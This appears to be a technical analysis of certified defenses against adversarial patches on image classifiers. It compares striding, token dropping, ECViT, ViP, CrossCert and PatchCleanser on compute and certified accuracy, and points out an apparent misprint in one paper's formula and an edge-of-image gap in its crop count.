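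Small objects are a problem at any strip width. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may suffer when only a small region of the image reveals the class, because many crops will not show that region. An object u pixels wide is at least partly visible in u + b − 1 crops. With 19-pixel strips and a 32-pixel patch, the winning class needs a lead of more than 100 votes, so the object must be at least 83 pixels wide if only the crops that show it vote for its class. With 37-pixel strips, the minimum rises to 101 pixels, because each extra pixel of strip width adds one crop that shows the object but raises the required lead by two votes. Images of smaller objects can still be certified if the background also points to the right class, as open water may do for a ship.

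## Can a defense use fewer crops and keep its guarantee?

A defense can keep only every tenth crop, for example, and recount how many of the remaining crops a patch can touch. Researchers call this striding, and the stride s is the distance in pixels between the starting points of successive crops. The proof still works because it needs only a fixed set of crops and the largest number Δ of them that one patch can touch. The winning class must still lead by more than 2Δ votes.

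Smoothed ViT combines striding with token dropping. On ImageNet, a stride of 10 leaves 23 of the 224 column crops. With strips 19 pixels wide, these 23 crops keep 686 tokens in total. By the previous section's count, processing them takes about as much compute as 3.5 plain passes, compared with 34 for all 224 crops.

### Counting the crops that a patch touches

A patch m pixels wide touches the crops of width b that start in a certain run of m + b − 1 consecutive pixel columns. With a stride of s, only every s-th column is a starting point. If one cuts the run into pieces of s columns, the last of which may be shorter, each piece contains at most one starting point. The patch therefore touches at most

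Δ = ⌈(m + b − 1)/s⌉

crops, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a 32-pixel patch, 19-pixel strips and a stride of 10, the run has 50 columns and Δ is 5. Xiang and colleagues give the same formula for networks with small receptive fields, with the width of the receptive field in place of b, and credit the proof to PatchGuard.

The appendix to Salman and colleagues' paper gives the formula as ⌈(m + s − 1)/s⌉, which omits the crop width b. This must be a misprint, because at a stride of 1 it gives Δ = m, or 32 for a 32-pixel patch, while the paper elsewhere uses m + b − 1, which is 50. The error may have come from copying m + s − 1 from Levine and Feizi, who use s for the crop width, while Salman and colleagues use it for the stride.

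The published results fit the version with b. For 19-pixel strips and a stride of 10, that version gives Δ = 5 for patches of both 1% and 2% of the image, and Δ = 6 for patches of 3%. The votes on a clean image don't depend on the patch size, so two patch sizes with the same Δ must have the same certified accuracy. ViT-Base certifies 36.9% of images at both 1% and 2%, and 31.4% at 3%. The printed formula would give Δ = 4 at 1% and Δ = 5 at both 2% and 3%, so the results for 2% and 3% would have to match. All six networks in the experiments show the pattern that the version with b predicts.

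Implementing the printed formula could produce false certificates. Against a 39-pixel patch at this stride, the formula would accept a lead of 11 votes, but a valid certificate requires at least 13.

### How much accuracy striding costs

With all 224 crops (a stride of 1) and a 32-pixel patch, the winning class must lead by more than 100 votes. A stride of 10 leaves 23 crops, and the winner must lead by more than 10 votes. If only two classes get votes, the closest result that qualifies is 17 to 6, which the worst patch can only turn into 12 to 11. The winner then needs 74% of the votes, compared with 73% at a stride of 1.

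The table shows the smallest lead needed for a certificate, calculated from the formula, and the certified accuracy Salman and colleagues report for ViT-Base with 19-pixel strips.

| Patch side | Stride | Δ | Smallest sufficient lead | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 pixels | 1 | 41 | 83 of 224 (37.1%) | 43.8% |
| 23 pixels | 5 | 9 | 19 of 45 (42.2%) | 40.6% |
| 23 pixels | 10 | 5 | 11 of 23 (47.8%) | 36.9% |
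| 32 pixels | 1 | 50 | 101 of 224 (45.1%) | 38.3% |
| 32 pixels | 5 | 10 | 21 of 45 (46.7%) | 37.7% |
| 32 pixels | 10 | 5 | 11 of 23 (47.8%) | 36.9% |
| 39 pixels | 1 | 57 | 115 of 224 (51.3%) | 34.3% |
| 39 pixels | 5 | 12 | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 32.0% |
| 39 pixels | 10 | 6 | 13 of 23 (56.5%) | 31.4% |

Clean accuracy falls only slightly, from 69.3% at a stride of 1 to 69.0% at 5 and 68.3% at 10. Salman and colleagues conclude that striding does not substantially hurt clean or certified accuracy. For certified accuracy, this holds against 32-pixel patches, where a stride of 10 reduces it by 1.4 percentage points, but against 23-pixel patches the same stride reduces it by 6.9 points.

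Rounding explains the difference. For a 32-pixel patch, the run has 50 columns, and 50/10 is exactly 5, so rounding loses nothing. For a 23-pixel patch, the run has 41 columns, and 4.1 rounds up to 5. The smaller patch touches five crops at only one in ten horizontal positions and four at the rest, but the rule has to count five at every position. Metzen and Yatsura's test for BagCert would recover part of this loss because it checks each patch position separately.

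Apart from the effect of rounding, using fewer votes seems to do little harm. Sorting the table's nine rows by required lead, as a share of the votes, also sorts them by certified accuracy, whatever their stride. At a stride of 10, the required lead is 47.8% and the measured certified accuracy is 36.9%. Interpolating between the rows for a stride of 1 gives about 36.5% for the same lead.

Rounding also explains why a larger stride can give a higher certified accuracy, as Salman and colleagues found when they varied the stride more finely. With a stride of 8, there are 28 crops, and the 32-pixel patch can touch up to 7 of them (50/8 = 6.25, rounded up), so the winner must lead by at least 15 votes, or 53.6%. A stride of 10 uses fewer crops and requires a lead of only 47.8%. For a given patch and crop width, the best strides divide m + b − 1 exactly or give a quotient just below a whole number,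 so that rounding up adds little. A stride that suits one patch size may therefore suit another badly, as the table shows for 23 pixels.

Because the formula for Δ rounds up, a defense can also use wider strips without increasing Δ. With a 23-pixel patch and a stride of 10, Δ is 5 for every strip width from 19 to 28 pixels. When Salman and colleagues widened the strips from 19 to 25 pixels in this setting, ViT-Base's certified accuracy rose from 36.9% to 40.9% and its clean accuracy from 68.3% to 70.3%. The other five networks gained between 2.8 and 4.7 points of certified accuracy. At a stride of 1, where each extra pixel of width adds one to Δ, the same change raised ViT-Base's certified accuracy by only 0.2 points.

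### A gap in the count at the edge of the image

The formula assumes that successive crops always start s pixels apart. This fails at the wrap if the crops wrap around the edge of the image and the stride does not divide the image width. For example, with a stride of 10 on an image 224 pixels wide, the crops start at columns 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 220. The next starting point is column 0 again, which is only four columns after 220.

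A 32-pixel patch at the left edge, on columns 0 to 31, touches six crops, although the formula gives five. Four of them start at columns 0, 10, 20 and 30. The other two wrap around from the right edge. The crop that starts at 210 ends at column 4, and the one that starts at 220 ends at column 14.

One extra crop can break a certificate. If the vote is 17 to 6 and the patch overlaps six crops that all voted for the winner, switching them makes the result 11 to 12. This can happen at only 11 of the patch's 193 horizontal positions, all near the left edge, but the certificate is supposed to cover every position. Levine and Feizi's proof avoids this problem because it uses a crop at every pixel column, with the same spacing all the way around.

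Salman and colleagues say that their crops wrap around, but not where the strided crops start or how they treat the edge. Their equal results for 23-pixel and 32-pixel patches show that they used the same Δ for both. If the crops started at 0, 10, ..., 220 and wrapped, the correct Δ would be 5 for 23-pixel patches and 6 for 32-pixel patches. So either the strided crops avoid the short gap between the last starting point and the first, or the figure for 32-pixel patches is too high. The published numbers fit both possibilities, and which one is right depends on how the released code places the crops.

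If the certified accuracy against 32-pixel patches at a stride of 10 does need correcting, it would be 31.4% instead of 36.9%. The table already gives 31.4% for 39-pixel patches, apparently using Δ = 6, and certified accuracy depends only on the votes and Δ. Striding would then lower certified accuracy by about seven points against 32-pixel patches too. The result for 39-pixel patches would also fall, because such a patch can touch seven crops near the edge. At a stride of 5, only the 32-pixel result would change, with Δ rising from 10 to 11. The short gap can also let a patch touch one more crop when the strips are wider, including the 25-pixel strips that did well against the 23-pixel patch.

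A defense can avoid the issue by using a stride that divides 224, such as 4, 7, 8, 14 or 16. For 32-pixel patches and 19-pixel strips, a stride of 4 seems a good choice. It leaves 56 crops, each patch touches at most 13 of them, and the winner must lead by at least 27 votes, or 48.2% of the total. The formula gives nearly the same share for a stride of 10, but with a stride of 4 the share also holds at the edge, though the defense needs more than twice as many crops.

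### One strip for each token column

The stride can be large enough that the strips don't overlap. If each strip is 16 pixels wide and starts on the token grid, 14 strips cover the image. Each keeps one column of 14 tokens, so together they have 14 × 14 = 196 tokens, as many as the full image. Apart from the extra class tokens, the vote takes about as much computation as one plain pass, although the network never combines information from two strips.

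For a 32-pixel patch, the formula gives

Δ = ⌈(32 + 16 − 1)/16⌉ = ⌈47/16⌉ = 3,

so the winning class must lead by more than 6 of the 14 votes. Because 16 divides 224, the count also holds at the edge. If only two classes get votes, 11 to 3 is enough and 10 to 4 is not. The winner therefore needs 79% of the votes, compared with 73% when all 224 crops vote. The same Δ covers patches up to 33 pixels wide. A 39-pixel patch can touch four strips, which raises the required lead to more than 8 votes and the winner's minimum to 12 of 14.

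This setting removes nearly all the extra computation, but its accuracy would have to be measured. The strips are three pixels narrower than the usual 19. They also cut the image at fixed places, so no strip shows the whole of a feature that crosses a boundary, whereas a neighbouring strip often would if the strips overlapped. The tables of Salman and colleagues cover only strips 19, 25 and 37 pixels wide, and sets of at least 23 crops.

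### Square blocks instead of strips

Striding helps block crops more than column crops, because it applies both horizontally and vertically. It reduces their number, which is 50,176 for an ImageNet image at a stride of 1, by roughly the square of the stride. The number that a patch can touch is the square of the corresponding number for columns:

Δ = ⌈(m + b − 1)/s⌉².

Using squares of 75 by 75 pixels with a stride of 10 leaves 23 × 23 = 529 crops, and a 32-pixel patch touches at most 11 × 11 = 121 of them. The guarantee then requires the winning class to lead by more than 242 votes.

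Salman and colleagues found that square blocks did worse than columns. They tried blocks from 55 to 115 pixels wide and strides of 7, 10 and 14. With the best combination, ViT-Base still certified up to 5 percentage points fewer images than with columns. Using all 50,176 of the 75-pixel blocks didn't close the gap, so striding did not cause it.

A 32-pixel patch touches 22.4% of all 75-pixel blocks and 22.3% of all 19-pixel columns, so exposure to the patch doesn't explain why columns do better either. Each block also shows more of the image than a column does, 5,625 pixels against 4,256. Levine and Feizi found a similar pattern on MNIST, where their classifier was much more accurate on strips than on blocks, although the strips showed slightly fewer pixels. A column probably helps because it spans the full height of the image and is therefore more likely to include part of the object.

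Voting over blocks is also slow. With 75-pixel blocks, a stride of 10 and token dropping, ViT-Small would need about 34 seconds for 1,024 images, roughly 50 times the 0.67 seconds of an undefended ResNet-50. Each block keeps about 32 tokens on average, so the 529 blocks together keep about as many tokens as 85 plain passes, each of which takes 0.4 seconds. Salman and colleagues claim that this setup is only 2.8 times slower than ResNet-50, which is far below this estimate.

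The figure of 2.8 probably comes from counting the stride in one direction only, which gives 23 crops per image instead of 529. With the measured 4.85-fold speed-up from token dropping, ViT-Small processes 1,024 blocks of this size in about 0.08 seconds. With 23 crops per image, the total is 1.9 seconds, or 2.8 times the ResNet's time. With 529, it is about 44 seconds, or 65 times the ResNet's time. The 65-fold estimate is higher than the one from the token count because dropping tokens saved less time per block than the number of dropped tokens would predict.

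Salman and colleagues seem to make the same slip in the opposite direction when they describe a stride of 18 as an 18-fold speed-up. They found that this stride gives about the same certified accuracy as using every block, but applying it both horizontally and vertically leaves 13 × 13 = 169 blocks, 297 times fewer than the full 50,176.

Rounding explains why this large stride does so well. The ratio (32 + 75 − 1)/18 is 5.89, which rounds up to 6, so the formula gives at most 6 × 6 = 36 of the 169 blocks touched by a patch. The winner must lead by at least 73 votes, or 43.2%, slightly less than the 44.8% required with all the blocks. However, 18 does not divide 224 evenly, so if the blocks wrap around the edge, a patch near the corner could touch 7 × 7 = 49 blocks. The required lead would then rise to 99 votes, or 58.6%. Because Δ, the maximum number of blocks a patch can touch, is a square,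 an extra row and column of crops matters much more here than an extra strip does when voting over strips.

At this stride, the blocks together take about as much compute as 26 plain passes. That is less than voting over every column crop, but columns at a stride of 10 take only as much as 3.5 passes, and columns certify more images at their best settings.

### Stopping the vote early

A defense doesn't always need every vote. If the first 113 of 224 votes are all for the same class, the other 111 can't change the winner. The defense can then return its prediction and skip nearly half of the passes.

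The certificate takes longer. After k unanimous votes, the worst that can still happen is that all 224 − k remaining crops vote for one rival. Against a 32-pixel patch, the certificate is then certain once

k − (224 − k) > 100,

which first holds at k = 163. Stopping there saves 61 crops, or 27% of the total. With a stride of 10, the prediction is fixed after 12 of 23 crops and the certificate after 17.

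These numbers are for the best case. Disagreement between the crops reduces the saving, because each vote for the runner-up delays the certificate by one crop. If the votes in the earlier 170 to 54 example arrive evenly mixed, the winner gets its 163rd vote only after about 215 crops, so the defense saves just 9 crops. With the vote of 150 to 74, the prediction is settled after about 169 crops. After about 188, the runner-up has 62 votes, so the winner can no longer reach 163 and the defense can stop without a certificate.

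Stopping this way keeps the guarantee because the defense stops only when the remaining votes cannot change the result, so its answer always matches that of the full vote. A looser rule may lose the guarantee. Suppose a defense first runs the 23 crops of stride 10, returns the winner if it leads by more than 10 votes, and otherwise runs all 224 crops. A clean image with a vote of 17 to 6 gets its answer in the first step. An attack can change that vote to 12 to 11, which sends the image to the full vote, where the other class might win. To certify the image, the defense therefore also needs the same class to lead by more than 100 votes in the full vote on the clean image.

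Early stopping also makes the running time depend on the image. An attacker who can't change the prediction may still switch enough votes to make the defense run more crops. A system that must answer within a fixed time has to allow time for all 224 crops. On a GPU that processes many crops at once, the defense can only stop between batches, which reduces the saving further.

Published work on stopping early seems to concern randomized smoothing, not crop voting. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* adapts the number of random samples to each image. It reports certification more than three times as fast, but with a certified radius (the size of the change the guarantee covers) that is smaller by 0.05. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* also uses an adaptive scheme, which takes fewer samples when the radius to be certified is set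 in advance.

Those savings don't carry over directly to crop voting. In randomized smoothing, a small sample can be enough to show that the winner's share is high on an easy image. In crop voting, even if the first 162 crops agree, the other 62 could all vote for the same rival and leave the lead too small, so the defense has to run at least one more crop.

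## Do grouping crops and better training cut the cost?

Striding saves time by leaving crops out. ECViT, a defense by Chen and colleagues, keeps all the crops but processes several in each pass, which they say reduces the number of passes from w, the image width in pixels, to b, the crop width. With 19-pixel crops on ImageNet, that would be 19 passes instead of 224. But each pass has to process 12 crops, so the total computation is about the same as with token dropping. ECViT also comes with a new training method that makes the votes more accurate. This can save time indirectly, because a more accurate network may need fewer or thinner crops.

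### How ECViT groups the crops

ECViT cuts the image into adjacent bands, each as wide as a crop (b pixels). In every layer, each token attends only to tokens in its own band. Each band needs its own class token, since a shared one would mix information from different bands. The network therefore computes the same vote for a band as it would if it ran on that crop alone. ECViT then shifts all the bands by one pixel and runs again. After b runs, it has a vote from every possible crop.

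An image 224 pixels wide takes ⌈224/19⌉ = 12 bands of 19 pixels, and 19 passes with 12 bands each make 228 crops. Only 224 of these are distinct. Four come up twice because 12 bands are four pixels wider than the image, so the last band wraps around onto the first. If the defense counted the repeated votes, a 32-pixel patch could switch up to 54 votes instead of 50. The vote count that Chen and colleagues define has exactly w = 224 terms, so ECViT presumably discards the repeats.

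Confining attention to bands saves little compute by itself, since attention between tokens makes up only about 4% of a plain pass. The rest depends on the number of tokens, which Chen and colleagues put at hb/p² per band, the same formula that gave too low an estimate for Smoothed ViT. By that formula, the 12 bands together have about as many tokens as the image, and the whole vote would take as much compute as 19 plain passes. But a square that lies across the border of two bands has to appear in both, each time with a different part masked. One pass therefore contains 12 × 29.75 = 357 tokens on average instead of 196, and the 19 passes take as much compute as 35 plain passes, compared with 34 for Smoothed ViT.

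The number of separate calls to the network falls from 224 to 19 per image. Each call has fixed overhead, so fewer calls can help when a system processes one image at a time. However, Smoothed ViT can get the same benefit by putting many crops into one batch.

### Bands that do not match the token grid

Chen and colleagues tested bands of 19, 25 and 37 pixels, none of which is a multiple of the 16-pixel token width. They write that ECViT selects the hb/p² tokens inside each band, but this formula gives 16.6 tokens for a 19-pixel band. They do not explain what happens to tokens that are only partly inside.

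The certificate depends on whether ECViT masks the pixels outside a band before it computes the band's tokens. If it does, as Smoothed ViT does, a 32-pixel patch touches at most 50 crops. A simpler implementation would compute all tokens once from the full image and assign whole tokens to the bands. The vote of a 19-pixel band would then depend on 32 or 48 pixel columns. A 32-pixel patch can overlap three token columns, which span 48 pixels, so it could influence 48 + 19 − 1 = 66 votes. The winning class would need a lead of more than 132 votes instead of 100. The formula Chen and colleagues use, Δ = m + b − 1, is correct only if ECViT masks the pixels first.

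### What the timings show

Chen and colleagues timed the full vote for 1,024 images on V100 GPUs, including image preparation. Their baseline, a ViT-Base that processes all 196 tokens of every crop, took 136.75 seconds. The table compares ECViT's measured speed-up over this baseline with two calculated speed-ups. The first assumes that the vote takes as much computation as b plain passes, as the claim of "w to b" suggests. The second assumes that it takes as much as b + p − 1 passes, as with token dropping.

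| Crop width b | ECViT-B, time | Measured speed-up | Expected for b plain passes | Expected for b + p − 1 plain passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 pixels | 16.63 s | 8.2 | 11.8 | 6.6 |
| 25 pixels | 22.72 s | 6.0 | 9.0 | 5.6 |
| 37 pixels | 40.50 s | 3.4 | 6.1 | 4.3 |

At every width, the measured speed-up is closer to the figure for token dropping. Chen and colleagues describe it as four- to eightfold, but at 37 pixels it is 3.4. Repeated crops may explain the low value. Covering the image takes seven bands of 37 pixels, so 37 passes produce 259 crops, 35 of which are repeats. If ECViT computes all 259, the vote takes as much computation as about 60 plain passes instead of 52, and the expected speed-up falls to 3.7.

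At 19 pixels, ECViT is faster than the token count predicts, probably because much of the baseline's time goes to work outside the network. ViT-Base needs nearly four times as many multiplications as ViT-Small but takes only 1.6 times as long in these measurements (136.75 seconds against 87.13). Some of the remaining time may go to making 224 masked copies of each image, and ECViT may save part of that work by preparing only 19 inputs.

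ECViT's 16.63 seconds and Smoothed ViT's 31.5 seconds are not comparable. The baseline took 136.75 seconds for 224 full passes, or 0.61 seconds per pass, while Salman and colleagues measured 0.95 seconds per pass on an A100, a newer and faster GPU. Chen and colleagues probably ran several GPUs at once or used lower numerical precision.

### Training on ever thinner bands

ECViT's training method borrows an idea from language models, which learn by filling in hidden words. The network gets part of an image and has to reconstruct some of what is missing. Reconstructing a whole image from a 19-pixel strip would be too hard, so Chen and colleagues get there in three stages:

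| Stage | Visible part of the image | Part to reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | the whole image |
| 2 | a band covering 30% | 60%, centred on the band |
| 3 | a band b pixels wide (8% for b = 19) | 30%, centred on the band |

The network does not reconstruct the pixels themselves. For each square, it predicts a description that a second, already trained network computes from the unmasked image. In one version, the second network is an autoencoder that compresses each square into one of a fixed set of codes. In the other, it is an ordinary vision transformer, and the target is its output vector for the square. At every stage the network also classifies the image, and training minimises

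classification loss + 1,000 × reconstruction loss,

where the factor of 1,000 keeps the two parts in balance. After the third stage, the network trains on classification alone, with attention confined to bands. Each of the four steps takes 30 epochs (rounds through the training images), and the baseline trains for the same total of 120.

With 19-pixel crops, the baseline certifies 28.7% of ImageNet images against 32-pixel patches. For the same total number of epochs, ECViT-B reaches 38.0% with only the first training stage, 39.7% with two stages and 40.7% with all three. Most of the gain therefore comes from the first stage, in which the network still receives more than half of the image. Using a vision transformer's output vectors as the training target instead of the autoencoder's codes changes the three-stage result only slightly, to 40.0%.

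The experiments don't include a network trained to classify gradually thinner bands without reconstruction, so it is unclear how much of the gain from the later stages comes from the reconstruction and how much from the gradual narrowing.

With crops 4 pixels wide on CIFAR-10's 32-pixel-wide images, ECViT-B certifies 76.4% of images against patches of 4 by 4 pixels, compared with 70.8% for the baseline. Better training has not made very thin crops competitive on this dataset. With crops 2 pixels wide, ECViT-B certifies only 70.2% of images, and its clean accuracy drops from 93.5% to 86.4%.

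### How strong the baseline is

On ImageNet, ECViT-B certifies 2.4 percentage points more images than the ViT-Base in Smoothed ViT, which certifies 38.3% with the same crop width and patch size. Its lead in clean accuracy is larger, at 73.5% to 69.3%. Chen and colleagues show a 12-point lead in certified images, but over a weaker ViT-Base that they trained as a baseline. They don't include Smoothed ViT, which appeared at the same conference in 2022, in their comparison.

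Their other results also suggest that they trained the baseline poorly. In their experiments, ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network with about as many parameters as ViT-Base, certifies 35.0%, six points more than ViT-Base. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, ViT-Base is ten points ahead of an even larger convolutional network.

ECViT's advantage in certified accuracy disappears for the smaller model. ECViT-S certifies 28.9% of images with 19-pixel crops, while the ViT-Small in Smoothed ViT certifies 31.6%. The comparison isn't exact, because ECViT uses Levine and Feizi's original voting rule with a threshold of 0.2, while Smoothed ViT gives each crop exactly one vote.

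### ViP changes only the starting point

*ViP*, a 2022 paper by Li, Zhang and Xie, provides a cleaner test of better training. For crop voting, ViP follows Smoothed ViT almost exactly, including the 30 epochs of training on random crops, but it starts this training from a different network. Smoothed ViT starts from DeiT, the transformer that Touvron and colleagues trained to classify full images, whereas ViP starts from a masked autoencoder, which first learned to reconstruct images from a random quarter of their squares.

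With 19-pixel crops and a stride of 1, this change raises certified accuracy against 32-pixel patches from 38.3% to 40.3% and clean accuracy from 69.3% to 70.4%. Training for 60 epochs instead of 30 gives 41.4% certified accuracy and 70.8% clean accuracy.

These results don't establish that reconstruction is especially good preparation for classifying crops, because the masked autoencoder is also more accurate than DeiT on full images. In Li and colleagues' experiments, its clean accuracy without crop voting is 83.7%, compared with 81.9% for DeiT. This difference is about as large as the gain on crops.

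ViP does not make the vote faster. Li and colleagues report cutting the time per image from 0.92 to 0.11 seconds, but for a different task, in which the defense only has to warn of a possible attack, not recover the right class. They give no running times for crop voting. Since ViP runs the same kind of network on the same crops as Smoothed ViT, its vote should also take the equivalent of about 34 plain passes.

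Li and colleagues also considered hiding a square of about 200 by 200 pixels and showing the rest of the image. They estimate that a 32-pixel patch would touch about 20,000 of the 50,000 possible crops. The winning class would need a lead of about 40,000 votes, or 80% of the total, so they kept the columns.

### The voting half of CrossCert

*CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) combines crop voting with a defense that masks the patch, and raises a warning when the two disagree. The voting half again follows Smoothed ViT. The paper doesn't report that half's certified accuracy separately, but it must be at least 39.5% on ImageNet against 32-pixel patches, because both halves are correct and certified on that share of images.

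This is more than Smoothed ViT's 38.3%, although the network had no reconstruction training. Zhou and colleagues started from a ViT-Base that had been trained to classify images from ImageNet-21k, which is much larger than the usual ImageNet. So pre-training on more images may help about as much as reconstruction does.

*MRCert* reports results for the voting half alone, starting from a masked autoencoder. With 19-pixel crops, voting alone reaches 71.4% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy against 32-pixel patches. The table compares the ViT-Base results for 19-pixel crops, 32-pixel patches and a stride of 1.

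| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ECViT's own baseline | 66.9% | 28.7% |
| Smoothed ViT | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| CrossCert's vote, ImageNet-21k start | not reported | at least 39.5% |
| ViP, 30 epochs | 70.4% | 40.3% |
| ECViT-B | 73.5% | 40.7% |
| CrossCert's vote, masked autoencoder start | 71.4% | 41.2% |
| ViP, 60 epochs | 70.8% | 41.4% |

The three methods that use some form of reconstruction are within about one point of each other in certified accuracy. ECViT's three stages don't seem to offer an advantage here over starting from a masked autoencoder, which needs no special training procedure for crops. But ECViT has the highest clean accuracy, possibly because of its longer training or its voting rule.

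*MRCert* also measures how often a certificate would survive an attack. Against 32-pixel patches, the correct class wins by the required margin of more than 200 votes on 12.1% of images. Stopping the vote early also works best on these images. If the votes arrive evenly mixed, the certificate is settled after at most 171 crops, at least 24% fewer than the full vote. The reduction would be smaller on most other images.

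Evaluating CrossCert, which combines voting with a masking defense, took 41 hours on ImageNet using a machine with four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs. Voting accounted for 16.5% of the running time on average across three datasets, and masking for nearly all the rest. If the share was the same on ImageNet, voting took about seven hours, or half a second per image. Smoothed ViT takes 0.03 seconds per image on an A100. The RTX 2080 Ti is older and much slower than an A100, which probably explains part of the difference. CrossCert may also process the masked tokens that Smoothed ViT drops.

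### Turning accuracy into speed

A defense can trade the extra accuracy for less computation. The next table shows this for 32-pixel patches, with computation calculated from the number of tokens and expressed in plain passes of ViT-Base. ViT-Large, which Li and colleagues also tested, has 24 layers instead of 12 and tokens of 1,024 numbers instead of 768, so each token takes about 3.6 times as much computation.

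| Defense | Crop width | Crops | Cost in plain passes | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ViT | 37 pixels | 224 | 52 | 73.2% | 38.2% |
| ECViT-B | 19 pixels | 224 | 34 | 73.5% | 40.7% |
| Smoothed ViT | 19 pixels | 224 | 34 | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| Smoothed ViT | 19 pixels | 23 | 3.5 | 68.3% | 36.9% |
| ViP | 19 pixels | 23 | 3.5 | 69.5% | 38.8% |
| ViP | 37 pixels | 23 | 5.4 | 75.3% | 38.3% |
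| ViP, ViT-Large | 19 pixels | 45 | 24 | 74.1% | 45.4% |
| ViP, ViT-Large | 19 pixels | 23 | 12 | 73.6% | 44.6% |

The first two rows show the gain from thinner crops. With 19-pixel crops, ECViT-B does at least as well as Smoothed ViT with 37-pixel crops on both measures, and its vote takes about a third less computation, assuming ECViT skips the few repeated crops.

ViP with 23 crops slightly exceeds the accuracy that Smoothed ViT reaches with all 224, using a tenth of the computation. The entire saving comes from striding, since Smoothed ViT with 23 crops needs the same amount of computation. Better training makes up for the 1.4 points of certified accuracy that Smoothed ViT loses by striding. This works less well for other patch sizes. Against patches that cover 1% of the image, ViP with 23 crops certifies 38.8%, well below the 43.8% of Smoothed ViT with all crops, because rounding up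 Δ lowers certified accuracy more at that size.

With 23 crops, ViT-Large takes about a third as much computation as ViP's ViT-Base with all 224, yet it certifies 44.6% of images instead of 40.3%. Running a large network on few crops therefore seems better than running a smaller one on all of them, for a given amount of computation. Li and colleagues didn't time these settings, so the computation estimate is based on the token count.

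As with Smoothed ViT, the results for 23 crops may be too high if the crops wrap around the edge of the image, as Li and colleagues say theirs do. Δ for a 32-pixel patch would then be 6 instead of 5, and the certified accuracy would be the one they report for 40-pixel patches. ViT-Base's accuracy would fall from 38.8% to 33.1%, and striding would no longer come close to the full vote. ViT-Large's would fall to 38.6%, which still matches Smoothed ViT with all 224 crops, at about a third of the computation.

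## Are defenses that mask the patch cheaper than voting over crops?

For a single prediction, masking and voting take about the same amount of computation. PatchCleanser, the best-known masking defense, hides one part of the image at a time and usually needs 36 passes. Voting over all 19-pixel crops takes as much computation as 34 plain passes if the network drops the masked tokens. PatchCleanser is far more accurate, but it needs 666 passes to certify an image, whereas crop voting certifies it from the votes already cast.

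### How double-masking works

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) masks parts of the image, because a patch has no effect once a mask covers it completely. The patch's location is unknown, so the defense uses a set of masks in which at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is.

Successive masks that start s pixels apart must be at least m + s − 1 pixels wide to cover every patch of width m. For 32-pixel patches on a 224-pixel image, the standard set has 6 × 6 = 36 square masks with sides of 64 pixels. Their left edges are at pixel columns 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. Horizontally, the masks at column 0 cover every patch that starts between columns 0 and 32, the masks at column 33 cover every patch that starts between columns 33 and 65, and so on.

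The defense then predicts as follows:

1. It runs the network on 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all 36 predictions agree, it returns that class.
2. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose prediction differs from the majority and adds every other mask to it in turn. If the prediction stays the same with every second mask, the defense returns it.
3. If no mask passes this test, the defense returns the majority class.

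If the network classifies a clean image correctly under each mask alone and under every pair of masks, the defense is guaranteed to return the correct class for every patched version of that image.

To see why, suppose an attacker adds a patch and mask M covers it. The patched and clean images are identical under M, so the network predicts A. The 36 predictions in step 1 therefore can't all agree on a wrong class. Step 2 could return a wrong class B only if some first mask gave B with every second mask. This can't happen because M is one of the second masks, and adding it hides the patch, so the network predicts A. Step 3 could return a wrong class only if A were not the majority, but then step 2 would already have tested M as a first mask and returned A, because every second mask gives A once M hides the patch.

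Like the proof for crop voting, this one works for any classifier.

### Counting the passes

| Task | Passes with 36 masks |
|---|---|
| Prediction when all masks agree | 36 |
| Prediction when one mask disagrees | 71 |
| Prediction in the worst case | 666 |
| Certificate | 666 |

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* that the 36 masks form 630 pairs, which with the 36 single masks makes 666 passes. An image that fails certification can take fewer passes, because the defense can stop at the first wrong prediction.

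When the prediction under one mask differs from the rest, the defense has to pair that mask with the 35 others. A successful attack may well cause this, because most patch positions lie inside only one of the 36 masks. If the patch fools the network whenever any of it is visible, the network predicts the correct class only under that mask. An attacker who wants to slow the defense down would instead try to make the network predict different classes under different masks, which pushes the number of network evaluations towards 666.

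Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal also describe a variant that needs at most 71 passes for any prediction. When two masks give different classes, the variant applies both at once and keeps the mask whose class matches the new prediction. If the network is right on every pair of masks, the mask that covers the patch is never eliminated. Each comparison eliminates one mask, so there are at most 35 comparisons. Certification still takes 666 passes, and clean accuracy is slightly lower because the variant accepts a disagreeing prediction on weaker evidence.

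On an RTX 2080 Ti, PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per image, about 40 times as long as an undefended ViT-Base, which took 16.7. Levine and Feizi's crop voting took 4,740 milliseconds, about seven times as long as PatchCleanser, but it used a convolutional network that processes every crop at full size. A vision transformer can drop the tokens outside each crop, which removes nearly all of PatchCleanser's speed advantage.

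PatchCleanser itself would gain little from token dropping. Each mask hides only 8% of the image and usually cuts through some tokens, which the network would have to keep. Dropping the fully hidden tokens would reduce the computation from 36 plain passes to about 34.

### Accuracy for the same computation

The next table compares PatchCleanser with ViP, one of the most accurate voting defenses, for 32-pixel patches on ImageNet. Both use ViT-Base, and their undefended networks have similar accuracy, 84.8% for PatchCleanser and 83.7% for ViP. The compute figures for ViP assume token dropping. The results for four masks come from a sample of 5,000 images.

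| Defense | Prediction, in plain passes | Certificate, in plain passes | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 36 or more | 666 | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| ViP, 224 crops, 60 epochs | 34 | no extra passes | 70.8% | 41.4% |
| PatchCleanser, 4 masks | 4 or more | 10 | 82.7% | 44.3% |
| ViP, 23 crops | 3.5 | no extra passes | 69.5% | 38.8% |

At either level of computation, PatchCleanser's clean accuracy is 13 percentage points higher than that of voting over crops. Its inputs show 92% of the image, while a 19-pixel crop shows 8%. Using fewer masks mainly reduces certified accuracy. With four masks, each has to be 128 pixels wide, and two of them can hide more than half the image.

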